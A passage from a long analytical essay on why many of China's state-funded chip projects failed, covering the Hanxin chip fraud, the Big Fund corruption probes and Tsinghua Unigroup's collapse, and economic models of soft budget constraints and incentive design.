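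The Chongqing plant was meant to make DRAM, the fast working memory in computers, with its first chips due in 2022. China already had a DRAM maker, CXMT, but the state thought one was not enough, according to *Tsinghua Unigroup's DRAM Fab Scheduled for Completion in 2021*, by the market research firm TrendForce. Unigroup hired Yukio Sakamoto, the former head of the Japanese memory maker Elpida, to run the business. But a source quoted in *Two more China chip projects go belly up* (2020) said the project lacked the people and reliable technology to move so fast. Sakamoto left in late 2021, and Unigroup, which had by then defaulted on its bonds, scrapped both plants in 2022.

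Fujian Jinhua, another DRAM venture, has existed mostly on paper since the US government put it on the Entity List and cut it off from American tools. Quanxin, in Jinan, most resembles Hongxin. It was founded in 2019 to make 14-nanometre chips, and its chief executive was Cao Shan, who had just left Hongxin. It ordered no equipment and built no factory. Hongxin and Quanxin are the two clearest cases of founders deceiving a local government, and Cao was involved in both.

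| Project | Announced budget | Main cause of failure | What could have shown the problem early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Nanjing | $2.8 billion | Private money never came | Bank proof of the investors' capital |
| Dehuai, Huai'an | 45 billion yuan | Private money never came, and the district couldn't replace it | The same proof, and the district's own budget |
| AMS, Huai'an | 13 billion yuan | Money ran out after the first chips | Financing committed for the production stage |
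| GlobalFoundries, Chengdu | About $10 billion | The partner left | Signed orders from customers |
| Unigroup, Chongqing | $100 billion | No technology, then no money | A licence or a working process |
| Unigroup, Chengdu | $30 billion | The parent's debts | The parent's accounts |
| Quanxin, Jinan | Not known | Nothing behind the plan | A call to the founder's former employers |

Only the Chongqing plant's weakness took a chip expert to spot. An accountant, a lawyer or anyone who made a phone call could have found most of the other weaknesses.

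### Hanxin, the relabelled chip

Most of these ventures collapsed before they had much of a product to test. Hanxin did have a product, but its reviewers praised it without testing it properly. It was a series of digital signal processors, chips that handle sound and other signals in devices such as mobile phones. Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented the first as home-grown in 2003, a decade before the Big Fund. Hanxin's funding was for research, not factories.

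Cong Cao, who studies Chinese science, gives the fullest account in *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗* (2008), an essay on scientific corruption that relies on Chinese press investigations. Chen had a real doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin, but it was in testing chips, not designing them. He told the university that he had been a chip design manager at Motorola, and it never asked to see his papers. In August 2002 he bought ten Motorola signal processors through his brother in the United States. He had workers sand off the Motorola name and a packaging company print the Hanxin mark in its place. He then built a music player around the chips as a demonstration. He also obtained false certificates stating that Chinese organisations had designed, made, packaged and tested the chip, including one that named SMIC as the manufacturer.

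On February 26, 2003, the Shanghai government's information office held a press conference to launch the chip. The review panel included members of China's national academies and the head of the chip group in the state research programme that funded the work. The panel declared the chip the first of its kind in China and said it met advanced international standards. Chen's company announced orders for more than a million chips. Over the next few years, Chen won more than forty grants worth over 100 million yuan.

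Cong Cao argues that exposing Chen would have been easy. A reviewer could have run the chip and compared the results with the specifications of existing products, which would have pointed to Motorola. Someone could also have asked which factory made the chip and which products the million orders were for. Cao writes that Chen won over well-known experts by various means, and he suspects that brokers helped choose friendly reviewers, though the official inquiry never mentioned any brokers. Cao also quotes a saying about China's most respected science foundation, that small grants get a big review and big grants get none.

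Insiders exposed the fraud. China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006) reports that a former colleague and, by some accounts, a group of laboratory assistants wrote to the government in December 2005. Cong Cao writes that insiders reported Chen to more than forty government bodies, which ignored them. An exposé appeared online on January 17, 2006. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* attributes it to an assistant who feared being implicated. The university called the allegations a fabrication and threatened legal action.

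The science ministry's experts then investigated for two months. IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher fakes chip* reports that none of the four Hanxin versions met its claimed specifications and that the first could not even play MP3 files. This fits Cong Cao's account if the music player ran on the relabelled Motorola chips and Chen's team separately made a weaker chip of its own. The university dismissed Chen on May 12, 2006. Ministries cancelled his projects and tried to recover the money, but two years later nobody had prosecuted him.

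Cong Cao suggests that Chen hoped to get enough grant money to hire people who could design a real chip, which would have made his lie true. Nobody can confirm that motive, but it resembles Tacoma's plan to start building and find investors later. It also resembles one possible explanation for Hongxin.

### The warning of October 2020

The planning agency complained about companies with "no experience, no technology, and no talent" on October 20, 2020, after a reporter asked about unfinished chip projects. According to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the agency's spokeswoman, Meng Wei, then promised four remedies. The agency would plan where projects went and concentrate them in fewer companies and regions, speed up the support measures issued that August, and set up an early-warning system with banks and investment funds. It would also report and hold to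 account those who caused major losses, on the principle that whoever supports a project is responsible for it.

Her description fits Hongxin's founders well but the other failures poorly. Dehuai had engineers and patents, and GlobalFoundries had everything she listed. Cities more often misjudged the finances. Jo's *China Halts Reckless Semiconductor Investments* cites Caixin's explanation that poorer localities underestimated how much capital a fab needs. Fabs also take longer to pay off than officials stay in office, and a new official may avoid a predecessor's project.

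Beijing News' *Chip projects should bear greater accountability* (2020) reported that the agency would publish details of the failed projects and hold those responsible to account. The agency does not appear to have published these details or named any local official punished under the new principle. Companies also kept announcing ambitious projects after the warning. In April 2021 a Shanghai company called Wusheng announced an 18 billion yuan investment plan, though a $3 billion project in Nanjing, begun the previous July, had made no progress. Tom's Hardware's *Major Chinese semiconductor company goes bankrupt* reports that a related company filed for bankruptcy in 2023 and that Wusheng later became insolvent. Li's *BYD, Huahong Take On Abandoned Semiconductor Fab Projects in China's Chengdu* (2023) reports that Chengdu, which had lost both GlobalFoundries and Unigroup, was still offering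 chip companies up to 500 million yuan each in December 2023.

The call to concentrate projects may have had more effect. In early 2024, Tom's Hardware expected ten new fabs to start production that year, built by established companies such as SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. The agency's policy may have caused this concentration, or the weaker entrants may have run out of money. In August 2026 the agency issued a similar warning about robotics, telling localities not to rush in blindly.

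### How many projects worked

Caixin counted more than 50 large chip projects in China by the end of 2019, with 1.7 trillion yuan in pledges. A dozen failures would be a little under a quarter of that total, but the list of famous failures is incomplete. Caixin also found at least 15 projects announced in Shandong province in 2019 alone, many of which ran out of cash and went on hold.

The record looks better when measured by finished plants. TrendForce found 44 fabs in China in early 2024, seven of them inactive, and another 32 under construction. But this count overstates the success rate, because it leaves out projects like Quanxin that never became fabs. Company numbers are even less informative. Tom's Hardware reports that 5,746 chip firms closed in 2022 and 10,900 in 2023, after the rush of registrations in 2020, but many of them had probably never received state money.

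China's chip drive did produce working companies. Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese fabs can now make 7-nanometre-class logic chips, the kind Hongxin promised, and calls the country's flash memory and DRAM world-class. SMIC is China's leader in logic, YMTC in flash and CXMT in DRAM.

CXMT is the most useful comparison, because its origins resemble those of the failures. It was founded in 2016 in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, with local government money. Tacoma and Dehuai began at about the same time, also with local government backing. By early 2020 CXMT was in mass production, and Caixin cited a forecast that it would reach 40,000 wafers a month, about 3 percent of the world's DRAM. Hefei kept paying for the $8 billion plant until it produced, while a district that spends a year's income on a fab has no money left for the second year. Better vetting may also explain part of the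 difference, but Caixin's account doesn't describe how Hefei checked the project.

### What output and utilisation leave out

China's chip industry as a whole has grown quickly. Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*, reports that companies in China with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan made 108.72 billion chips in 2015 and 484.28 billion in 2025, an average growth of about 16 percent a year. In August 2026 the planning agency announced that the main Chinese foundries, or contract chipmakers, had used more than 90 percent of their capacity in the first half of the year. It also said that listed chip companies' net profits had risen 99 percent on revenue growth of 12.8 percent, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 (*国家发改委：全链条推动集成电路关键核心技术攻关取得决定性突破*, 2026).

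The output figure counts chips, so a simple power regulator worth a few cents counts the same as a processor. Project Blue's *China's integrated circuit production reaches a historic high* (2025) describes the growth as concentrated in older processes, above 28 nanometres. The total also likely includes chips made in China by foreign companies, such as those from Samsung's and SK Hynix's flash memory plants. Those chips are not evidence of the quality of state-backed projects.

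Utilisation compares the wafers a fab processes with the number it could process. Two fabs that can each handle 100,000 wafers a month, and run 90,000, both report utilisation of 90 percent. If each prints 500 chips on a wafer, the first, with a yield of 90 percent, ships 40.5 million working chips a month. The second, with a yield of 45 percent, ships half as many. The second fab could use more public money to double its capacity and match the first one's output, and the national output figure would be the same as if it had doubled its yield instead. Neither utilisation nor output measures whether a chip still works after five years in a car.

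Profits are better evidence, because a fab with poor yield has to spread its costs over fewer chips. But profits in 2026 also reflect a shortage. China's chip exports in January and February were worth 72.6 percent more than a year earlier, while the number of chips sold abroad rose only 13 percent and the average price rose 52 percent (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who thinks that some Chinese memory makers have passed the difficult stage of raising yields. This is only an opinion, but it may well be right.

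Independent measurements of yield are scarce. Chipmakers everywhere treat yield as a trade secret, so Chinese firms' secrecy is not suspicious in itself. An outside laboratory can cut a chip open and confirm its process node, but it cannot tell from one chip how many others the fab threw away. Even durability figures often come from the makers, such as YMTC's claim that one of its flash chips survives 4,000 write-and-erase cycles.

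The best outside evidence of quality is that demanding customers buy the chips. The Shanghai Stock Exchange reports that China Resources Microelectronics is shipping silicon carbide power chips in volume to leading carmakers. Such sales are good evidence of the quality of those products, but not of the industry's average quality.

### Were the failures the price of success?

Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, argues in *China's Semiconductor industry in failure phase* that the collapses are part of how Chinese industrial policy works. He says the state puts far more money into a market than it can absorb, thousands of companies appear, and the unprofitable ones fail. He sees the same pattern in smartphones, where a few giants survived. Zhang Honglei, a director at a Wuhan company that makes chip components, told NPR that with so many state-funded firms, some were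 bound to fail.

This argument holds for failures that teach something. AMS's attempt at a new kind of memory may have been a reasonable bet, and Unigroup's plan for a second DRAM maker might have been one too if the company had found a technology to use. Some of the money was also recovered. Rongxin bought Dehuai's assets, the chipmaker Hua Hong took over the GlobalFoundries site, and the carmaker BYD built a plant where Unigroup had planned its flash fab.

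But Hutcheson's mechanism depends on competition, and Hongxin, Quanxin and Tacoma ran out of outside money before they had a chip to sell. Nobody learned anything about chipmaking from them that a check of the founders and their capital wouldn't have shown.

The timing doesn't support Hutcheson much either. SMIC had been operating for about two decades by the 2020 rush, and YMTC and CXMT were already under way, so none of the three came out of the 20,000 firms that registered that year. The wider boom may have helped all three by training engineers and creating customers for Chinese equipment makers, but Hutcheson doesn't show that it did.

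The failed projects also took resources from those that survived. Jiang Guangzhi, an official in Beijing's city technology bureau, warned in 2019 that cities competing for the same few leading companies were creating excess capacity and spreading resources too thinly. One lithography machine sat unused and mortgaged at Hongxin, and another went to auction in AMS's bankruptcy.

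## What do the Big Fund corruption cases show?

The Big Fund did not invest in Hongxin, and most of its largest investments went to companies that now make working chips. But in the summer of 2022, China's anti-corruption authorities began investigating the people who ran the fund, including its president and the former head of the company that manages its money. They also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, which the fund had backed. Zhao appears to be the only prominent figure among them whose sentence the authorities have published, and his crimes concerned property and service contracts.

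### How the fund came to check itself

The fund has raised money in three phases. Caixin's *China's Big Fund III Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) reports 138.7 billion yuan for the first, in 2014, and 204.2 billion for the second, in 2019. The third began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder. China Development Bank, a state lender that finances government policy, has been a major investor from the start, alongside state companies such as the phone operator China Mobile.

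Chip manufacturing received 67 percent of the Big Fund's first phase, design 17 percent, packaging and testing 10 percent, and equipment and materials 6 percent, according to *Another Executive of China's Biggest Chip-focused Fund Under Probe* (Zou, 2022). In a TechNode opinion piece, *Why is China investigating the state-backed semiconductor Big Fund* (2022), Stewart Randall, a consultant who helps Western technology companies expand in East Asia, listed the main recipients as YMTC, with between 13.5 and 19 billion yuan; two SMIC plants, with a combined 16.7 billion; and the contract chipmaker HLMC, with 11.6 billion.

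One company, Sino IC Capital, managed all of this. Caixin's *Head of Firm That Runs National Chipmaking Investment Fund Steps Down* (2020) reports that an arm of China Development Bank owned 45 percent of the manager. This made the bank the manager's biggest known owner, and it also invested in the fund and lent directly to chip companies. Lu Jun, who ran Sino IC Capital from 2014, came from the bank. When he left in December 2020, an executive from the bank's investment arm replaced him.

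The same people handled an investment at several stages. Sino IC Capital's staff looked for a company, assessed its plans and arranged the deal. One of them might then join the company's board, where a director is supposed to notice missed targets and report them. Later the same manager had a say in whether the company deserved more money and when the fund should sell its shares. The fund's board approved major projects, but it presumably relied on what the manager told it. Anyone who reported bad news later was also admitting that an earlier judgement, perhaps their own, had been wrong.

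For example, Clarke reports in *Another China 'Big Fund' executive is detained* that Ren Kai, a vice-president of Sino IC Capital, was a director of several chip companies, including Sanan Optoelectronics. While he was on Sanan's board, the Big Fund and Sanan set up a joint investment fund worth $7 billion.

Private venture funds also supervise the companies they choose and finance, and a board seat is one of the best ways to learn what is happening inside a fab. But investors in private funds can compare managers and refuse to pay into the next fund. The Big Fund's owners were mostly state bodies instructed to build an industry, and they had no second manager for comparison.

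Ownership was also circular. A Bloomberg story that TechCentral republished in August 2022 reported that the fund had invested in several of Unigroup's projects, including YMTC, and that Unigroup had become a minority shareholder of the fund. Randall describes the fund's second phase as buying into the suppliers and customers of companies it already supported. When a fab tests a new machine before buying it, the sale is normally good outside evidence of the machine's quality. That evidence is weaker if one fund owns shares in both the fab and the toolmaker, although the fab still has its own yield to protect.

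Other investors followed the fund's choices. Randall estimates that the first phase attracted up to 500 billion yuan of private capital, more than three times its size. Those investors could see which companies the fund had picked but not why, because, according to Bloomberg, it did not make its investment standards public.

### The investigations

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency, made most of the announcements. It investigates party members first, then passes criminal cases to prosecutors. TechNode's *China's semiconductor Big Fund executive Ren Kai reportedly under investigation* (2022) dates the first inspections of companies the fund had invested in to September 2021. Clarke writes that the National Audit Office spent about a year examining how the fund had handed out its money.

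On July 15, 2022, the commission disclosed that it was investigating Lu Jun, as Yicai Global's *China's Chip Industry Could Be Shaken Up by State Fund Chief's Probe* reports. Later that month, authorities took away Ding Wenwu, who had led the fund since 2014 and previously ran the industry ministry's electronics department. Caixin broke that news before officials confirmed it. Wang Wenzhong, a partner in one of the smaller funds through which the Big Fund invested, was taken into custody on the same day. By August 10, the commission had confirmed investigations of at least six current and former executives, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China's Scandal-Struck Chip Industry 'Big Fund'* (2022). An investigation of Ren Kai followed in September.

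Lu's case is the best documented of these. In January 2023 the party expelled him and the commission accused him of taking bribes, embezzling public funds and abusing his position. Ann Cao, in *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft*, adds that he had bought and decorated company properties for his "personal enjoyment" and accepted gifts that could have affected his work. The commission then handed him to prosecutors. At least sixteen months later, after the third phase began, the advisory firm China Policy (*the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*) still described Lu and Ding as awaiting trial. No verdict on either man appears to be public.

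| Person | Post | Public accusation | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu Jun | Head of Sino IC Capital, 2014–2020 | Bribery, embezzlement, abuse of position | Awaiting trial (China Policy) |
| Ding Wenwu | President of the fund | No details found | Awaiting trial (China Policy) |
| Wang Wenzhong | Partner in a sub-fund | No details found | No result by January 2023 (Cao) |
| Du Yang, Yang Zhengfan, Liu Yang | Current and former managers at Sino IC Capital | "Serious violations" of discipline and law | Under investigation, August 2022 (Caixin) |
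| Ren Kai | Vice-president of Sino IC Capital | No details found | No result by January 2023 (Cao) |

The industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, also came under investigation in July 2022. Lists of the fund's fallen leaders often include him, but one of Bloomberg's sources said his case had no direct connection with the fund.

### Tsinghua Unigroup's debts and Zhao Weiguo's crimes

Unigroup was partly private. In 2010 Beijing Jiankun, an investment company in which Zhao held 70 percent, became a major shareholder alongside Tsinghua University. Over the next decade Zhao turned Unigroup into a chip group by buying other companies. Qin (2025), in *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*, reports that Unigroup paid 16.2 billion yuan for the phone-chip designers Spreadtrum and RDA, $2.5 billion for a controlling stake in the network-equipment maker H3C, and 2.27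 billion euros for the French company Linxens. Unigroup's assets rose from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019.

Zhao paid for much of this with short-term debt. A bond may fall due within a few years, but a new fab may take far longer to earn back its cost, so Unigroup had to keep selling new bonds to repay the old ones. This worked as long as lenders believed the university, and behind it the state, would step in. In 2018 the university began to sell its stake. From March 2019 Unigroup could not issue new bonds, and in November 2020 it defaulted.

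The bond buyers' refusal was one of the few outside checks that worked here, and it came more than three years before the arrests. Lenders did not need to inspect a fab to refuse. But they had lent freely while they could count on a rescue, relying on the implied guarantee instead of examining the business.

A court-supervised restructuring began in July 2021 and ended in a 60 billion yuan takeover led by two investment companies, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital. Zhao called the proposed takeover a "crime". The new owners' platform completed the transfer on July 11, 2022, and authorities detained Zhao five days later.

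On May 14, 2025, a court in Jilin province sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve, a sentence that Chinese courts usually commute to life in prison. It convicted him of embezzlement, of illegally enriching friends and relatives, and of harming a listed company. His associate Li Luyuan was on the other side of the deals:

- Between 2018 and 2021, companies she controlled bought property cheaply that Unigroup should have bought. The court valued the stolen state assets at more than 470 million yuan.
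- Between 2014 and 2021, Zhao gave her and other associates profitable Unigroup business, or bought construction management from her companies at inflated prices. This cost the state more than 890 million yuan.
- In 2019 he had a listed company lease projects to her far below the market price, at a loss of about 46 million yuan.

These sums add up to about 1.4 billion yuan, less than half a percent of Unigroup's assets in 2019. The court counted only what prosecutors could prove, but any losses it missed would have to be many times larger than this total to explain the default. Zhao's borrowing, for which he was not convicted, did far more damage than his thefts.

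### Did corruption make the chips worse?

The published charges and verdict do not concern defective chips, false yield figures or failed fab inspections. Qin reports that Zhao's crimes mainly involved a science park in Beijing and the construction of a campus serving YMTC. YMTC is among the fund's clearest successes, so the corruption proved in court took place next to a plant that makes good memory chips. Ren Kai's case is similar, since according to Clarke he was responsible for the investments in YMTC, CXMT and SMIC.

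In 2022, Randall judged the fund's main investments a success, with HLMC as a possible exception, and said most of the waste was in projects funded by local governments. His business depends on good relations with the industry, but the surviving companies' record since then has supported his judgment.

The available evidence does not show that the corruption was harmless. A company might bribe a fund manager to win money that should have gone to a better company, or to make him overlook a missed target. It might also give him a gift after a sound investment, which would be a crime but would not affect the chips. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know who paid, when, and what the manager did in return. The commission has published none of this about Lu Jun. Nobody can say what the rejected applicants would have built, either.

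The best evidence of dishonest reporting comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, not from the corruption charges. The sources said that in July 2022 senior officials examined a report on how the chip industry would cope with tighter American sanctions, and realized that advances might have been overstated and that many investments had produced little. If this is accurate, falsely optimistic claims had reached the top of the government, but the sources didn't say which companies or officials had made them.

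### Why the authorities publish so little

The commission accused Du Yang, Yang Zhengfan and Liu Yang of "serious violations of discipline and laws" but gave no details when it announced the cases, according to the South China Morning Post's *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe*. This is its usual wording. A later notice may describe the misconduct in general terms, and a court may eventually publish amounts and dates.

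Even a published verdict can leave out details a funder would want to know. In October 2026 a court in Ningbo sentenced Xu Chuanzhi, a former senior discipline inspector, to 12 years for bribery. Xinhua's *Former senior disciplinary inspector sentenced to 12 years in jail for bribery* (2026) reports that he took 10.72 million yuan before he retired and 25.87 million yuan afterward, and that he helped people with project contracts, but it names no project or company. In a smaller chip case, TechNode's *Chinese chip company NSI's former executives sentenced to four years for embezzlement* (2024) reports that the public learned of a November 2023 verdict three months later, from a company statement.

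Chinese officials have not explained their silence about the fund, so their reasons can only be inferred. Investigators may want to keep other suspects from learning what they know. Details of a failed project could embarrass the senior people who approved it, and information about a company's weaknesses could help American officials decide where to tighten export controls. A simpler reason may be that the commission's job is to punish misconduct by party members, and it has no duty to explain failed investments.

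Foreign courts have no such reasons to be discreet. In May 2026 the High Court of the British Virgin Islands set aside a $125.9 million repayment that a Unigroup subsidiary made to Linxens in December 2020, three days before a bond default. The court found that the subsidiary was "plainly hopelessly cash flow insolvent" when it paid. Lenders to similar groups can learn from the ruling what to look for.

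The commission's notices remind city officials that taking bribes is dangerous, but they don't show whether Lu's bribes bought a place in the portfolio, whether a colleague objected, or whether barring managers from the boards of funded companies would have helped. The next fund can therefore replace the people and keep the arrangement that made their conduct hard to detect.

### Do the prosecutions show that oversight works?

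This reply has some merit. Auditors and inspectors were examining the fund and its companies months before the first July announcement, and they pursued both the fund's president and the head of its most famous investment. The court that tried Zhao ordered his recovered gains returned to the organisations he had harmed.

But the inspections came late. The court dated Zhao's offences from 2014, and the fund had committed its first-phase money by the end of 2018, about three years before the inspections began. An investigation at that point can recover some money and deter other managers, but it cannot stop a payment, as an outside check before each instalment could have done. Inspectors can take bribes too. Xu was punished for offences that included taking bribes for help with the "handling of cases".

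Randall suspected that Beijing was looking for scapegoats for its missed self-sufficiency targets. The timing fits, since Bloomberg described leaders as angry about slow progress. Ren Kai's detention fits less well, because his investments included the companies that had done best. But a government disappointed with the whole industry might also have blamed the people who backed its most successful companies.

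Prosecutions may also make officials avoid risk. The China Project's *After a year of corruption scandals, China's national chip fund forges ahead* counted eight investments by the fund in 2022, against 14 in 2021, and none from late March through August. That pause started more than three months before the commission named Lu, so fear of prosecution may not have caused it. The audit may already have slowed the fund, as may Shanghai's Covid lockdown, which began in the same weeks.

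Whatever the cause, the caution didn't last. In 2023 the fund put 14.56 billion yuan into a single company linked to CXMT and about 13 billion into YMTC. Officials who fear blame would probably put large sums into proven manufacturers, but so would officials who have learned from Hongxin. The two groups differ mainly in how they treat an unproven company with a good idea, which can't be judged from the number of deals.

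### What changed in the third phase

The third phase has 19 shareholders. TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) lists the finance ministry's share as 17.4 percent and that of China Development Bank's investment arm as 10.5 percent. Large state banks have joined them, including China Construction Bank, which promised to pay 21.5 billion yuan within ten years, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into Big Fund III to Boost Chip Development* (2024). The schedule gives the bank time to see results before it has paid everything, but this would be a check only if the payments depended on the results, and the bank announced no such condition. Caixin still described Sino IC Capital, which is 45 percent owned by the development bank, as the fund's manager.

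The choice of investments has changed more than the ownership. TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) reports a move away from building fabs and towards advanced packaging, equipment, materials and computing chips. This might make checking easier, because an existing fab can test a new etching machine on its own wafers within months, whereas it takes years to show that a new fab works. The test will be most convincing when the fab and the toolmaker share no shareholders, but the fund's holdings make such fabs harder to find in China.

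The fund's earlier phases are selling some of their shares in listed chip companies, including the chip designer Anlogic (Caixin, *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature*, 2026). In June 2026 the fund also became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, which issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to the fund and four other investors in exchange for their 49 percent of its Beijing subsidiary (Ann Cao, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout*, 2026). The fund now holds more shares with a public price, and SMIC has to publish accounts, but these cover the whole group and so give less information about how well any one plant performs.

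Other state funds are multiplying. Shanghai's third chip fund raised its capital to 6 billion yuan in early 2026, mostly from the city's own investment companies. A national venture capital fund approved in December 2025 separates roles more than the Big Fund does. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) names different managers for the national fund's Beijing and Yangtze Delta regional funds, so its owners will at least be able to compare the managers. That fund covers new technology in general, and nothing indicates that the Big Fund has copied the arrangement.

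Officials are also asking for "patient capital", investment that accepts more risk and waits longer for a return. In July 2026 the party's main theoretical journal ran three commentaries supporting it within a week, and the state insurer China Life announced a 5 billion yuan chip fund. Feng (2026) reports in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* that China Life's partner in the fund is a sister company, so this investor too will be checking itself. The insurer said it would choose companies with substantial technical know-how and an established research system, a standard that would have excluded Hongxin's founders in 2017.

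Long-term investment suits chipmaking because yields rise slowly. But an investor who agrees to wait ten years needs interim results, such as independently confirmed yield figures, to tell a slow project from a hopeless one. China Life's announced standards apply when it chooses a company. Neither China Life nor the Big Fund appears to have published a test that a company must pass before receiving more money.

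## Why would fast public money weaken checking?

A funder that sets no test for its next payment has to decide each time whether to continue, after it has already spent much of its money. Economists have explained why it will often keep paying even when it knows the project is bad. They have also studied why builders neglect what a funder can't see, and why local officials may chase quick results. None of this work is about chip plants, and the evidence for some of it is weak.

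### Why a funder pays again for a bad project

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms in socialist economies, where losses seldom led to bankruptcy. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes firms that can spend more than they earn because another institution, usually the state, will cover the difference through subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap loans. The more a firm expects a rescue, the softer its budget constraint and the less it responds to prices. Kornai's later *Soft budget constraint* adds that a single bailout does not create the problem.

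Most explanations of soft budgets were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that soft budgets can also arise when a funder cares only about profit. In their model, a founder seeks money for a project that is either good or bad. A good project costs one unit of money and pays off after one period, while a bad project takes two periods and costs one unit in each. The founder knows which kind it is, but the funder finds out only after making the first payment.

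Suppose a bad project needs two payments of 1 and returns 1.2 if it is finished, but nothing if it stops halfway. The funder cannot recover the first payment, so it gains 0.2 by making the second. Overall it spends 2 to get 1.2, a loss of 0.8. It could threaten in advance to stop bad projects, but founders can see that stopping would cost the funder 0.2, so they apply anyway. This inability to refuse more money to a failing project is called the soft budget constraint, and here it arises without sympathy or political pressure.

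Suppose urgency leads the government to value any finished plant at an extra 0.3, because it looks like progress towards self-sufficiency. If a project returns only 0.8, the government would normally stop after the first payment, since finishing it costs 1. With the extra 0.3, the project is worth 1.1 to the government, so the government finishes it and loses 1.2 in money.

| | Returns 1.2, no premium | Returns 1.2, premium of 0.3 | Returns 0.8, no premium | Returns 0.8, premium of 0.3 |
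|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the funder when finished | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Gain from making the second payment | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Does the funder continue? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overall result, as the funder counts it | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.9 |

The original model does not include the premium, but Dewatripont and Maskin make a similar point. A central funder that counts benefits beyond its own profit, in their case the founder's private gains, refinances bad projects even more readily than a bank would.

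The premium also makes checking applicants beforehand less worthwhile. If 30 of 100 applicants have the bad project, which returns 1.2, a perfect check without the premium saves the funder 0.8 on each, or 24 in all. With the premium, the funder loses only 0.5 on each bad project, so the check is worth 15. Its value falls further if it delays the good projects. An urgent funder that skips checks may therefore be acting sensibly, given what it values.

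This result depends on the government paying the premium for *any* finished plant. If it valued only plants that make good chips, a bad project would still cost it 0.8 and the check would keep its full value. But then somebody would have to tell good plants from bad ones, which is the hard part of judging a fab.

The model assumes that founders of bad projects gain if the project is finished and lose if it is stopped early. Some founders gain either way, through salaries or side contracts, and Dewatripont and Maskin note that threatening to stop the project doesn't deter them. If Hongxin's owners were like this, the soft budget constraint can explain why the district kept paying but not why the owners applied. Legal threats may not help much either, because a funder who needs the founder to finish the project won't want the founder sent to prison.

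Officials also have personal reasons to keep funding a failing project. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that bureaucrats who supervise failing state firms prefer to keep them afloat and gamble on a recovery, because privatising them would mean admitting a loss and their own failure. An official who approved a chip plant has much the same reason to make a second payment, even when it makes no financial sense. An official who takes over the plant later can admit the loss without admitting a personal failure.

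Dividing the money between lenders can make refusal believable. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, two banks have 1 unit of capital each, so a founder with a bad project must ask the second bank for the second payment. The second bank can't see how carefully the first supervised the project, and it takes a share of the return. The first bank therefore has less reason to supervise well, which lowers the expected return, say from 1.2 to 0.9. Because 0.9 is less than the second payment of 1, the second bank will refuse, and founders with bad projects who foresee this don't apply. But a central government that can print money always has the second payment available.

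China's local governments fall between these cases. A district can run out of money, as Dehuai's did after putting in more than a year's income. But founders who expect a province or the central government to step in may act as if the district's money were unlimited.

If the theory is right, funders should be more reluctant to stop a project the closer it is to completion, and more weak applicants should apply where they expect rescues. It would be wrong about chips if funders abandoned half-built plants as readily as barely started ones, or if a government that began refusing rescues kept attracting the same mix of applicants. The Chinese evidence is mixed. Wuhan officials kept supporting Hongxin after its private partner defaulted, but local governments let Tacoma, Dehuai and AMS fail, which would not happen under a very soft budget constraint.

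### Rewarding speed when nobody can see quality

A builder who never asks for a rescue may still do poor work if the funder rewards the wrong thing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that many jobs pay a fixed wage, even though people work harder when pay depends on results, because most jobs have several parts and some are much easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by test scores, teachers may spend less time on curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure. Some may even cheat. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

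In the model applied to a chip plant, a builder divides effort between speed, *s*, and quality, *q*. The funder can measure speed but not quality, and pays a fixed sum plus a reward, *a*, for each unit of measured speed. The builder's cost depends only on total effort, *s* + *q*, and the builder will do a certain amount of work without any reward because some work is pleasant.

When *a* is zero, the builder doesn't mind how that work is divided and will follow the funder's instructions. When *a* is above zero, the builder earns more for the same total work by moving hours from quality to speed, so *q* falls to zero. If a plant without quality is worthless, however quickly it goes up, the funder does best to set *a* at zero and pay a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

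Effort is rarely so interchangeable. In the more general case, the best reward for speed is:

*a* = (B_s − B_q × C_sq / C_qq) / (1 + *r*σ² × (C_ss − C_sq² / C_qq))

B_s and B_q are the values to the funder of one more unit of speed and one more unit of quality. C_sq / C_qq is how much quality effort the builder drops for each extra unit of speed effort. The numerator is the value of speed minus the value of the quality lost to it. The denominator grows with the builder's dislike of risk, *r*, and with the error in measuring speed, σ². The terms in C_ss and C_sq describe how steeply the cost of effort rises.

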